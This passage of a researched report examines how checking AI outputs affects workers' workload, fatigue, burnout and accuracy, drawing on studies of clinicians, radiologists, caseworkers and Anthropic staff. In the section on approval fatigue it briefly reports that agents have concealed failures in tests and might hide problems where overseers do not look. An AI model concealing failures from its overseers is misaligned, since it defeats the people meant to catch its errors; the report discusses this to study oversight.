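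Oversight may also take up the time of someone other than the developer who used the tool. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more code changes, and review time per change was 91% longer. Review time probably includes waiting as well as reading. If so, the queueing model would predict this increase when output rises faster than the number of reviewers. The comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the difference.

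Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) used the records system at UC San Diego Health to time doctors answering patients' messages. An AI system drafted replies that the doctors could edit or ignore. Doctors with access to the drafts spent about 22% more time reading and wrote replies that were about 18% longer, but the time they took to reply did not change significantly. A draft saves typing, but the doctor has to read it as well as the patient's message. The study dates from 2023, so better drafts might now need less editing, though doctors would still have to read them.

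The most detailed recent measurements come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own employees. Anthropic has an unusually large number of agents, and by August 2026 those that staff ran in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Some of these sessions were devoted to "meta-work", which includes planning for other agents, reviewing what they produce and building dashboards to monitor them. The share of sessions spent on meta-work had risen from 10% to 22%, and was highest in infrastructure, at 29%.

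The rise to 22% shows fairly clearly that managing agents has become a much larger part of what Anthropic's staff use Claude for, but it does not measure how much of their time they spend checking agents. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, an automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so the figure counts sessions, not hours. It also includes writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting ways of working, which are closer to preparation than to oversight.

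Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long staff would need to read everything their agents write, by converting the output into words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that reading a week's output would take marketing and communications staff 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43, which is more than a 40-hour week. Engineers and researchers would have more than six million words to read, which would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Much of this is presumably intermediate output that nobody needs to read, but someone still has to decide which parts matter, and checking them takes a good deal longer than reading at 250 words a minute.

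Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention limits what the agents can produce. Hochstein rightly objects that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the fan-out example, a person who runs ten agents instead of five leaves each idle half the time without losing any output. Idle agents cost an employer much less than idle staff would, so waiting time may be high only because people start more agents than they can attend to. The waiting becomes a problem if people respond by approving work faster than they can judge it.

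Staff also have less of the day left for checking. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Company growth explains some of the increase, but it was 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. In the benefits office, more meetings would raise occupancy just as more claims would.

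Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and its staff have more access to them and more reason to use them than almost anyone else. Its figures are therefore a better guide to how heavy users of agents may work in the future than to how ordinary offices work today.

### What workload scales measure

Two people can spend the same time on a review, yet one may find it much more demanding. Researchers often measure how demanding a task feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance, each from 0 to 100.

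In the original version, raters also compare the six items in pairs, choosing which contributed more to the workload of that task. These choices determine how much each rating counts. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average, which can understate the load of office work. Suppose a benefits reviewer gives 80 for mental demand, 90 for time pressure, 75 each for effort and frustration, 35 for performance and 5 for physical demand. The average is 60, but without physical demand, which hardly applies to reading claims, it would be 71.

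NASA-TLX measures how demanding a task felt. It doesn't measure hours worked or burnout, and it has no agreed threshold for overload.

Perceived workload can also change when the time spent does not. Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied clinicians at Stanford Health Care who tried AI-drafted replies for five weeks and used them for about a fifth of their messages. The time they spent reading and writing did not change, but their workload scores on a short questionnaire derived from NASA-TLX fell by about 14 points. Starting from a draft may be easier than starting from a blank page even when it takes just as long. However, the study had no comparison group, and clinicians may have rated the work as lighter because they hoped the drafts would help.

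## Overload, fatigue and burnout

The Stanford study of AI-drafted replies suggests that hours alone aren't enough to predict whether checking and correcting AI outputs will exhaust someone. Psychologists have several models of work stress, and each emphasizes a different feature of compensating work.

### Demands, roles and illegitimate tasks

Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues proposed the job demands-resources model in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as tight deadlines or angry customers. Resources, such as a say in how to do the work or a colleague to ask, help people meet those demands or recover from them. In the original model, high demands lead to exhaustion, and a lack of resources leads to detachment from the job. Later versions add that demands do more harm when resources are scarce.

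Suppose both reviewers in the benefits office are busy 92% of the time. One can pass a difficult claim to a specialist and later hears whether the decision was upheld on appeal. The other has neither form of support. The model predicts that the second reviewer is more likely to burn out, even though both face the same demands.

Design gaps can add demands or remove resources. If the system lacks context, staff face the added demand of finding it. If the screen has no field for a correction, the reviewer loses a resource, which is control over the result. Figures on the hours staff spend making AI usable measure only demands, and they miss emotional ones such as the effort Duke's nurses put into their calls about sepsis. AI can also be a resource, for instance when it takes over a dull task. In *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a review of 43 studies, Fang,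 Han and Ma (2026) argue that AI can change demands, resources and control at the same time.

One study in their review surveyed 416 professionals in South Korea three times and found no significant direct link between AI adoption and burnout. But adoption was associated with more job stress, and stress with more burnout. The link was weaker among people who felt confident using AI, which fits the model if confidence counts as a resource.

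In the 1960s, Robert Kahn and colleagues drew attention to two other sources of stress. Role conflict occurs when people face expectations they can't all meet, and role ambiguity when they don't know what others expect of them. A caseworker who must both follow the system and use independent judgement has a role conflict. Cutting the number of claims would reduce the workload, but the conflict would remain in every claim where the system is wrong. Role ambiguity takes an unusual form in checking, because a reviewer who finds no errors all day can't tell whether there were none or they missed some.

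The psychologist Norbert Semmer and colleagues in Bern studied illegitimate tasks, which people feel they shouldn't have to do. These tasks may seem unnecessary because better organisation would have avoided them, or unreasonable because they belong to somebody else's job. Semmer's group argues that they cause more stress than the effort alone would, because being given them feels disrespectful.

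Much compensating work could count as illegitimate. Dealing with the custody error in the benefits office takes each caseworker only three minutes a day, but it may still annoy them every day if they know that a developer could fix the error. In *Radiologist burnout*, Parikh and Lexa (2026) write that when an AI tool marks something harmless on a scan, some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree, which slows them down and can cause resentment. Whether a task feels illegitimate also depends on who caused it. A developer may regard correcting an agent's code as part of the job, but feel differently when a colleague's agent wrote it.

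### "Brain fry"

For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (March 2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. They asked AI users whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could cope with, which the researchers called "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% said they had. Those who did described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches. After a long session going back and forth with AI, one finance director could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

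Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed little. These percentages are differences in questionnaire scores. On a five-point scale, for example, a 12% increase would take an average fatigue score from 2.5 to 2.8. The difference is modest, but this is one of the few results specifically about oversight.

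Bedard and colleagues also link brain fry to more errors, more decision fatigue and a stronger intention to quit. BCG says in its summary that brain fry can increase all three, but a single survey can't establish causation. People who already want to leave may be more likely to call their work exhausting, and tired people may remember more of their mistakes.

The 14% figure is limited evidence because it counts everyone who reported ever having brain fry, including people who had one bad afternoon. The survey question also combines AI use with oversight and relies on respondents to judge the cause of their own fatigue. ITPro reports that the rate was highest in marketing, at 26%, although marketing staff are not usually employed to monitor AI systems. Axios reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. They were often early adopters, so the results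 may partly reflect how much AI they used.

Bedard and colleagues found lower burnout scores when AI replaced repetitive tasks, but no such difference in mental fatigue. This is the most useful result for telling fatigue from burnout. The two findings are compatible because someone can be glad to lose a tedious task and still end the day tired from checking the AI's work. Axios blurs the distinction by saying that replacing routine work can reduce brain fry.

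BCG's page on the study emphasises how leaders and organisations shape the use of AI, rather than how much people use it. That may be right, but BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in presenting brain fry as a problem that good management can solve.

### More work at a company that didn't require AI

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months of 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 in-depth interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. The American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) gives their findings.

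Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering. People sent prompts during lunch and meetings, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. These prompts didn't feel like work, but some employees later realised that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Many also kept several tasks going at once, so they often had to switch attention and check outputs. One engineer said that instead of working less, "you just work the same amount or even more."

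Some of the extra work fell on engineers, who had to review, correct and finish code that colleagues in other roles had written with AI. Requests often came through chat messages or a quick visit to someone's desk, so they were easy to leave out of plans. In the stress models, AI counts as a resource for the designers and the extra work as a demand on the engineers. Some engineers might also have seen the work as illegitimate.

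Ye and Ranganathan warn that this growth in work can lead to fatigue and burnout, but their article gives no measurements of either. It describes research still in progress at one company, with no similar company for comparison. The observations are good evidence of how extra work builds up when nobody orders it, but they don't show how often that ends in burnout, and eight months may be too short to find out.

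### Radiologists in China

In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), the largest study to measure both AI use and burnout, Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023. They asked how often each had used AI to interpret images in the past year and measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Radiologists counted as burned out if they scored high on either exhaustion or detachment, a looser definition than one that requires both.

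Burnout affected 42.9% of radiologists who regularly used AI and 37.3% of those who did not. However, the regular users worked longer hours and read a median of 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the rest. A difference in workload can produce a gap in burnout even if AI has no effect. For example, suppose burnout affects 50% of radiologists with heavy workloads and 30% of those with lighter ones, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of AI users have heavy workloads but only 40% of non-users do, burnout will affect 42% of users and 38% of non-users.

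Liu and colleagues therefore weighted the answers so that the two groups were similar in workload, age, income and other respects. This reduced the gap in burnout from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3 (40.9% among AI users and 38.6% among the others). More than half of the original gap was thus due to these factors, and factors that the survey did not measure may explain some of the rest.

The reported 20% increase in the odds of burnout from AI use sounds larger than 2.3 points. The two weighted percentages imply an increase in the odds of only about 10%, so the 20% figure presumably reflects further adjustments in the statistical model.

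Some details suggest that AI contributed to burnout. The odds of burnout were 17% higher among radiologists who used AI regularly than among those who seldom or never did, and 39% higher among those who used it consistently. The association was also stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads and those with little enthusiasm for AI. The job demands-resources model would predict this if AI added a demand that busy people could not handle. But hospitals with the most work may use AI the most, which could produce a similar pattern.

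By contrast, a later Chinese survey of radiologists and technicians at 68 public hospitals found that radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Parikh and Lexa, who compared the two surveys, consider the evidence inconclusive. The earlier survey asked how often people used AI, while the later one asked how long they had been using it. Both results could be correct if AI is tiring at first and people get used to it. Alternatively, those who found it most tiring may have stopped using it or left their jobs, so the remaining long-term users were the ones who had coped well.

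### Clinicians who check AI-written notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and corrects. Most studies of scribes found less fatigue, even though scribes, like the benefits system, turn people who used to produce the work themselves into reviewers.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes or no scribe for two months. Compared with the group without a scribe, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with Microsoft's DAX Copilot and by 0.23 points with Nabla. The 95% confidence interval for Nabla ran from a fall of 0.46 to a rise of 0.01, so the trial could not quite rule out that it had no effect. Burnout measures were secondary outcomes, and the researchers say larger trials need to confirm these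 findings.

Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% and DAX Copilot made no significant difference, but the evidence of reduced exhaustion was slightly stronger for DAX Copilot. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so the notes needed checking.

In a trial at the University of Wisconsin, researchers gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe at randomised start times, so they could compare clinicians who already had it with those still waiting. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360, a medical education site. In interviews with ten clinicians afterwards, themes included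 a lower mental load and more attention to the patient. The hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial, with no funding from the scribe's maker.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two scribes in turn. Burnout related to work and personal life fell with both, but work on records outside scheduled hours hardly changed. The trial had no control group working without a scribe, so it is better evidence for choosing between the two products than for the effect of having one.

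Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports a trial of a different tool, which summarises a patient's records. In the trial, 284 clinicians either had the summaries for 90 days or worked as usual. Clinicians with the tool interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries and saved about 1.2 seconds each time they worked on a record. More than half raised concerns about accuracy or other limitations. Strangely, their task load still fell by 27 points on a 400-point scale, and their burnout scores also fell slightly.

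Task load fell in the trial, and clinicians ignored most of the summaries. These results don't support Yesil Science's argument that distrust forces clinicians to double-check every summary, which creates another mental burden. Clinicians may have found it reassuring to have a summary available for the occasional complicated patient. They also knew which group they were in, and people who receive a tool meant to help them may report feeling better even if they rarely use it. The same effect could explain part of the benefit in the scribe trials.

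Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger improvements. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% across six American health systems. They acknowledge that the early adopters may have wanted to please their managers, because the survey was not anonymous. Abridge, which makes the scribe, employed at least one of the researchers.

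At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days among clinicians who completed both surveys. But Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 30% responded to the 42-day survey, and that the group has invested in Abridge. If burnout did not change among the other 70%, the fall across all clinicians would be about 6 percentage points instead of 21. Rebecca Mishuris, the group's chief health information officer, said in a Mass General Brigham announcement that the modest time savings in a later study were unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout.

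Other studies found no clear improvement. At Sutter Health in California, burnout fell from 42.1% to 35.1%, but Fang and colleagues note that a drop of this size in such a small group could easily be due to chance. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot that saved frequent users an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, with no significant change in burnout.

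Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined some of these results. Across three studies, the odds of burnout with a scribe were on average 0.47 times the odds without one (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). The prediction interval, which is the range of effects another hospital might see, was 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout there could fall sharply or rise sharply. This range is so wide mainly because there were only three studies, and Gong and colleagues rate their certainty about burnout as low.

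They also estimate that work exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points, again from three studies. They label this result as evidence on scribes, but one of the three is the Stanford study of drafted replies to patients, so the average is better read as evidence about AI that drafts text for clinicians.

### Why the results differ

AI scribes take over a task that many clinicians dislike. Their notes are also unusually easy to check, because the clinician has just had the conversation and knows what the note should say. By contrast, a caseworker reviewing a claim has usually not met the claimant and must look up the facts before judging the recommendation.

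Tools that add a task have a worse record. In Gong and colleagues' review, an alert for sepsis in children raised perceived workload from 43 to 57 on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale. In another study, radiologists who used an AI tool on prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case instead of 15.7, with no significant change in perceived workload. But a decision tool that guided staff through massive blood transfusions lowered perceived workload from 64.5 to 57.1 in a simulation, where it replaced a paper protocol.

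Staff are probably also less likely to be overloaded when they can choose whether to use AI. The Wisconsin trial included only clinicians who were willing to use a scribe, and clinicians who received record summaries could ignore them. The intensive care nurse in California, by contrast, had to evaluate every alert, including the false ones. Choice does not prevent overload by itself, since staff at the company in the Berkeley study were overloaded even though none of them had to use AI. One person's choice to use AI also does not protect colleagues from the work it creates. Designers at the company chose to write code with AI, and engineers who had not made that choice corrected it.

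People have to check more carefully when an error could do more harm. A wrong dose in a clinical note can be serious, but the clinician usually has a chance to correct it before anyone acts on it. A radiologist who misses a tumour may not get another chance to find it for months. Parikh and Lexa cite research suggesting that people blame radiologists more for missing something if an AI tool had detected it. It can therefore be riskier for radiologists to disagree with an AI warning, even when they are right.

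These differences tend to occur together. Most scribe studies involve a voluntary tool that replaces a disliked task and makes errors that are fairly easy to catch, so they can't show which of these features matters most. The benefits office has none of these advantages. Its caseworkers have to use the system, which takes away the straightforward claims and leaves the difficult ones, and a mistake may leave a family without rent money. The scribe trials are therefore a poor guide to how the office's reviewers will feel after a year.

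### How much of this is cause and effect

Only three of the 43 studies in Fang and colleagues' review were randomised trials. All three took place in health care, and one tested an app designed to treat nurses' burnout, which has little to do with oversight. Most of the other studies asked the same people about both their AI use and their wellbeing. Someone having a bad month may describe their workload, their software and their health more negatively, which creates a correlation even if none of them affects the others.

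Burnout can also influence how much people use AI. An exhausted doctor has more reason to try an AI scribe, so a survey might show more burnout among users even if the scribe helps. A study that follows the same people over time can instead overstate the scribe's benefit. Doctors may volunteer when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would have felt better two months later without any new tool.

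Randomised trials avoid these problems but have others. Doctors know whether a scribe is writing the notes, so their expectations can affect their answers. Most trials are also short. Gong and colleagues found that follow-up in scribe studies typically lasted 8 to 12 weeks, whereas burnout develops over a long period. A tool could lift people's mood in its first two months and still wear them down over two years, particularly if managers fill the time it saves with more patients.

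Hardly any study separates oversight from the rest of AI use. Liu and colleagues asked how often radiologists used AI, not how much time they spent checking it. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, none of which directly measured the burden of verifying AI outputs, and concluded that it remains unknown whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to checking. Bedard and colleagues did compare high and low oversight, but the differences they report are in effort, fatigue and overload, not burnout.

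Evidence on people whose main job is oversight is even thinner. Fang and colleagues list 20 studies that measured burnout or one of its main features among workers including nurses, radiologists, delivery riders, hotel staff and university teachers. None focuses on people employed mainly to review an AI system's decisions. Content moderators, who review posts that software has flagged, are probably the closest large group. But they also see violent and abusive material, so it would be hard to tell how much of any distress came from the reviewing itself.

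A direct test would keep AI use the same and vary only the oversight. Benefits offices could give all their caseworkers the same system, randomly assign half to review its recommendations for a year, and measure burnout before and after. The trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, at the end, 30% of caseworkers without review duty and 40% of reviewers were burned out. That would require about 70 offices of ten caseworkers, and probably more, because colleagues in the same office tend to have similar experiences.

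## What overload does to checking and to trust in decisions

Burnout takes months to develop, but an overloaded reviewer can start missing errors the same afternoon.

### From too many claims to missed errors

Suppose the benefits office's system begins flagging 120 claims a day instead of 80, and a quarter of its recommendations still seem to conflict with a written policy. Proper reviews would take 90 × 6 + 30 × 15 = 990 minutes a day, but the two reviewers have 720. If they kept to their usual pace, as the queueing formula assumes, the backlog would grow by 270 minutes of work every day. Most people speed up instead. If the reviewers still give each ordinary claim six minutes, they have only six minutes for each of the other 30 claims, which need 15. They then spend less time looking up the policy, the part of the review most likely to reveal an error.

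A reviewer who can't look up the policy has to rely on quicker cues, such as how well the recommendation is written. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft survey in which workers who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking. One worker said they used it to save time and "don't have much room to ponder over the result".

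These shortcuts last because they usually work. If 6 of 80 flagged recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves all 80 unread is right 92.5% of the time and may never hear about the six errors. Approval becomes routine, and the reviewer gets less practice at deciding claims, which makes the next error harder to recognise.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and few have measured how busy people were. An exception is a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues of on-screen reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. Dismissing a reminder was the easiest way for them to clear the screen, as approving a recommendation would be for a hurried caseworker. The study was observational, so the kind of patient who triggers many reminders may explain part of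 the effect.

### Why careful reviewers miss errors

Even people who are trying hard miss more as they keep watching for something that seldom happens. Psychologists have studied this effect, called vigilance decline, since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, so he had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from his work. The same limit may not apply to reviewers reading claims in an office, because their work is more varied and they can pause.

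People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This low-prevalence effect comes from the rarity itself, not from how long someone has been looking. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because they had learned to stop looking sooner.

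Reviewers of a more accurate AI system catch a smaller share of its errors, but fewer errors get through overall. In a thousand pictures, people would miss about 35 of the 500 tools in the first case and 3 of the 10 in the second. The danger is that an employer counts on reviewers to catch the few serious errors.

Automation bias, which requires a recommendation, is the tendency to accept one despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked difficult questions that participants could decline to answer, and chose ones on which the AI advice was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to the advice cut "I don't know" responses from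 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%. Participants' confidence nearly doubled.

"I don't know" is a useful answer in a benefits office, because it sends the caseworker to a specialist or back to the claimant. But the experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, where most of its answers may be right. Participants may also have known nothing that contradicted the advice, so the experiments are a loose test of automation bias.

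A study at the Wharton School comes closer, because participants could have worked out the right answers themselves. In the study's first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online tried seven logic puzzles designed to suggest an obvious but wrong answer (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Some participants could consult a chatbot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

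### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

AI agents repeatedly ask for approval as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that this kind of "oversight degrades the overseer". People become less attentive as they grant many requests in a row, a decline called approval fatigue. For each approval, they need to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has done so far and what could go wrong next, but the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

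One argument is that people respond to overload by skimming and approving. They then do less of the reasoning that the work used to require, so they lose skill and know less about what is going on. That makes them worse at overseeing and less able to notice the decline. People who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues add that overload could affect how AI systems are trained, because developers often train them on users' reactions. If tired people approve any plan that reads smoothly, training on their approvals could favour smoothly written plans over sound ones, which would make careful oversight even harder.

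The position paper draws on other people's research, which supports some of its claims better than others. There is good evidence that people accept wrong suggestions, that they take shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work, and that unused skills fade. There is less evidence that AI has a lasting effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which they describe as initial evidence.

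The claim that overseeing AI causes the decline is mostly an inference, because much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked its work. For example, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, participants who lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Giving up early would matter a great deal in checking, which has no natural end. But participants had been getting answers from the AI rather than looking for errors, and a drop in performance just after losing help is different from a loss of skill over a year.

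Nobody has yet observed the training loop from start to finish, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They also suggest that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems there. Agents have concealed failures in tests, but those tests haven't shown agents choosing where to hide failures based on a particular person's habits.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also say that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is stronger. Fast change may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already learned to split tasks into small pieces they could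 test.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and records of the agent's reasoning will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that a tired person still has to read the explanations.

### Why reliable AI makes checking harder to motivate

A reviewer with plenty of time and energy still needs a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that employers have to pay more for careful checking as AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates their 2025 model and proves a more general version.

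In the model, the AI system is wrong with probability p. A worker who puts effort e into checking catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose an employer can see whether answers are correct but not how hard the worker checked, so it pays a bonus R for each correct answer. Checking affects the bonus only when the AI system was wrong. Compared with approving everything unread, it raises the worker's expected pay by R × p × q(e), where p is the chance that the AI system is wrong and q(e) is the chance that a worker making effort e corrects the error. A worker who cares only about pay and effort will check if the extra pay is worth more to them than avoiding the effort. If p halves, R has to double to give the worker the same incentive to check.

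Suppose a full check takes a benefits reviewer $2 worth of effort and always catches an error, while approving a claim unread catches none. With 6 errors in 80 claims, p is 0.075, so the bonus has to be at least 2 ÷ 0.075, or about $27 a claim. The office pays it on all 80 claims, including the 74 the system already got right, and so spends about $2,133 a day for $160 worth of effort. If the developers halve the errors to 3, the cost doubles to about $4,267.

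An office might sensibly decide not to pay the bonus. With 6 errors in 80, checking is worth the effort if an average error does more than $27 of harm, but the office gains from paying the bonus only if an error costs it more than about $356 (27 ÷ 0.075). Between those two figures, checking is worth the effort, but it is cheaper for the office to let errors through. If the number of errors halves, this range widens to between $53 and $1,422.

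The result depends on several assumptions:

- The employer can't observe effort and pays only according to whether answers are correct.
- The worker knows how often the system is wrong, but can't tell which answers are wrong without checking.
- The worker's pay can't fall below zero. A fine for each wrong answer would be cheaper than a bonus, but as errors became rarer, the necessary fine would grow until it exceeded the worker's wages.

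Yin and colleagues prove that under any bonus scheme based only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as errors disappear. For the most flexible schemes, the lower bound they prove on this payment grows more slowly than 1/p, so the doubling in the example is specific to simple bonuses.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. If the office planted a known mistake in 4 of the 80 recommendations and paid $40 for each one a reviewer caught, each claim would have a 5% chance of earning $40, which again makes a check worth $2. The bonuses would cost $160 a day, however rare the system's own errors became. They tested this with simulated workers who behave as the model assumes, so they haven't yet shown that real reviewers would respond the same way.

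Real workers also care about claimants and their own reputations. Knowledge at Wharton, summarizing Bastani and Cachon's work, says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of the model, not a result.

Some evidence suggests that people make less effort as AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs to assess with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each CV and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Financial incentives can make people somewhat more careful. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI advice less and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

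Bastani and Cachon conclude that checking takes less work if the system is reliable on some kinds of case and unreliable on others, and workers know which is which. A benefits reviewer who knew that nearly all the errors involved shared custody could check those claims closely and approve the rest quickly.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

An explanation should make checking quicker, because it shows the reviewer how the system reached its recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in an MIT Solve competition for social projects. According to the HBS AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 less specialised screeners judged 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others saw the recommendation with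 written reasons.

Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than screeners without it, especially when it recommended rejection. The AI's written reasons made people more willing to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the paper, in which the reasons led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel wanted to keep. Lane and colleagues conclude that persuasive text replaced independent checking.

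Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the study, reports that overall, people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% for people who saw no AI advice. If that is right, the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the research, found that reasons raised agreement by 12 points on subjective criteria, where a screener has little to check the advice against.

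Accounts of the experiment differ on whether advice with explanations was better than no advice. The 2025 conference paper reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone, while Wright's account reports a benefit only from recommendations given without reasons. "Wrong" here means that the expert panel disagreed, and experts can misjudge a new idea. Everyone in the experiment screened quickly, so the results can't show how much the time pressure contributed.

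Explanations help when people can test them. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which explanations had opposite effects on two tasks. On visual puzzles, people who read the AI system's explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, while people who saw only its estimated chance of being right corrected 37.5%. With about 20 people in each group, the differences in error correction were not statistically significant. On logic questions from an American law school admission test, people who saw explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI system's answer.

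A reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage it refers to, but has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. In the benefits office, "savings of $14,000 on page 3 of the bank statement" takes seconds to check, while "the claimant's finances appear inconsistent with need" could take longer to check than the original claim.

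Knowledge of the subject also helps. In a study of skin lesions reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), doctors resisted misleading explanations better than laypeople. But an explanation that leads people to disagree with the AI more often doesn't necessarily help them catch more errors. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation emphasised gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

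### A hotline where staff noticed the wrong scores

Screeners at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline did much better than the laboratory results would suggest. The county introduced its risk score in August 2016 and later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong information, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. As a result, screeners had seen some scores that were too low and others that were too high.

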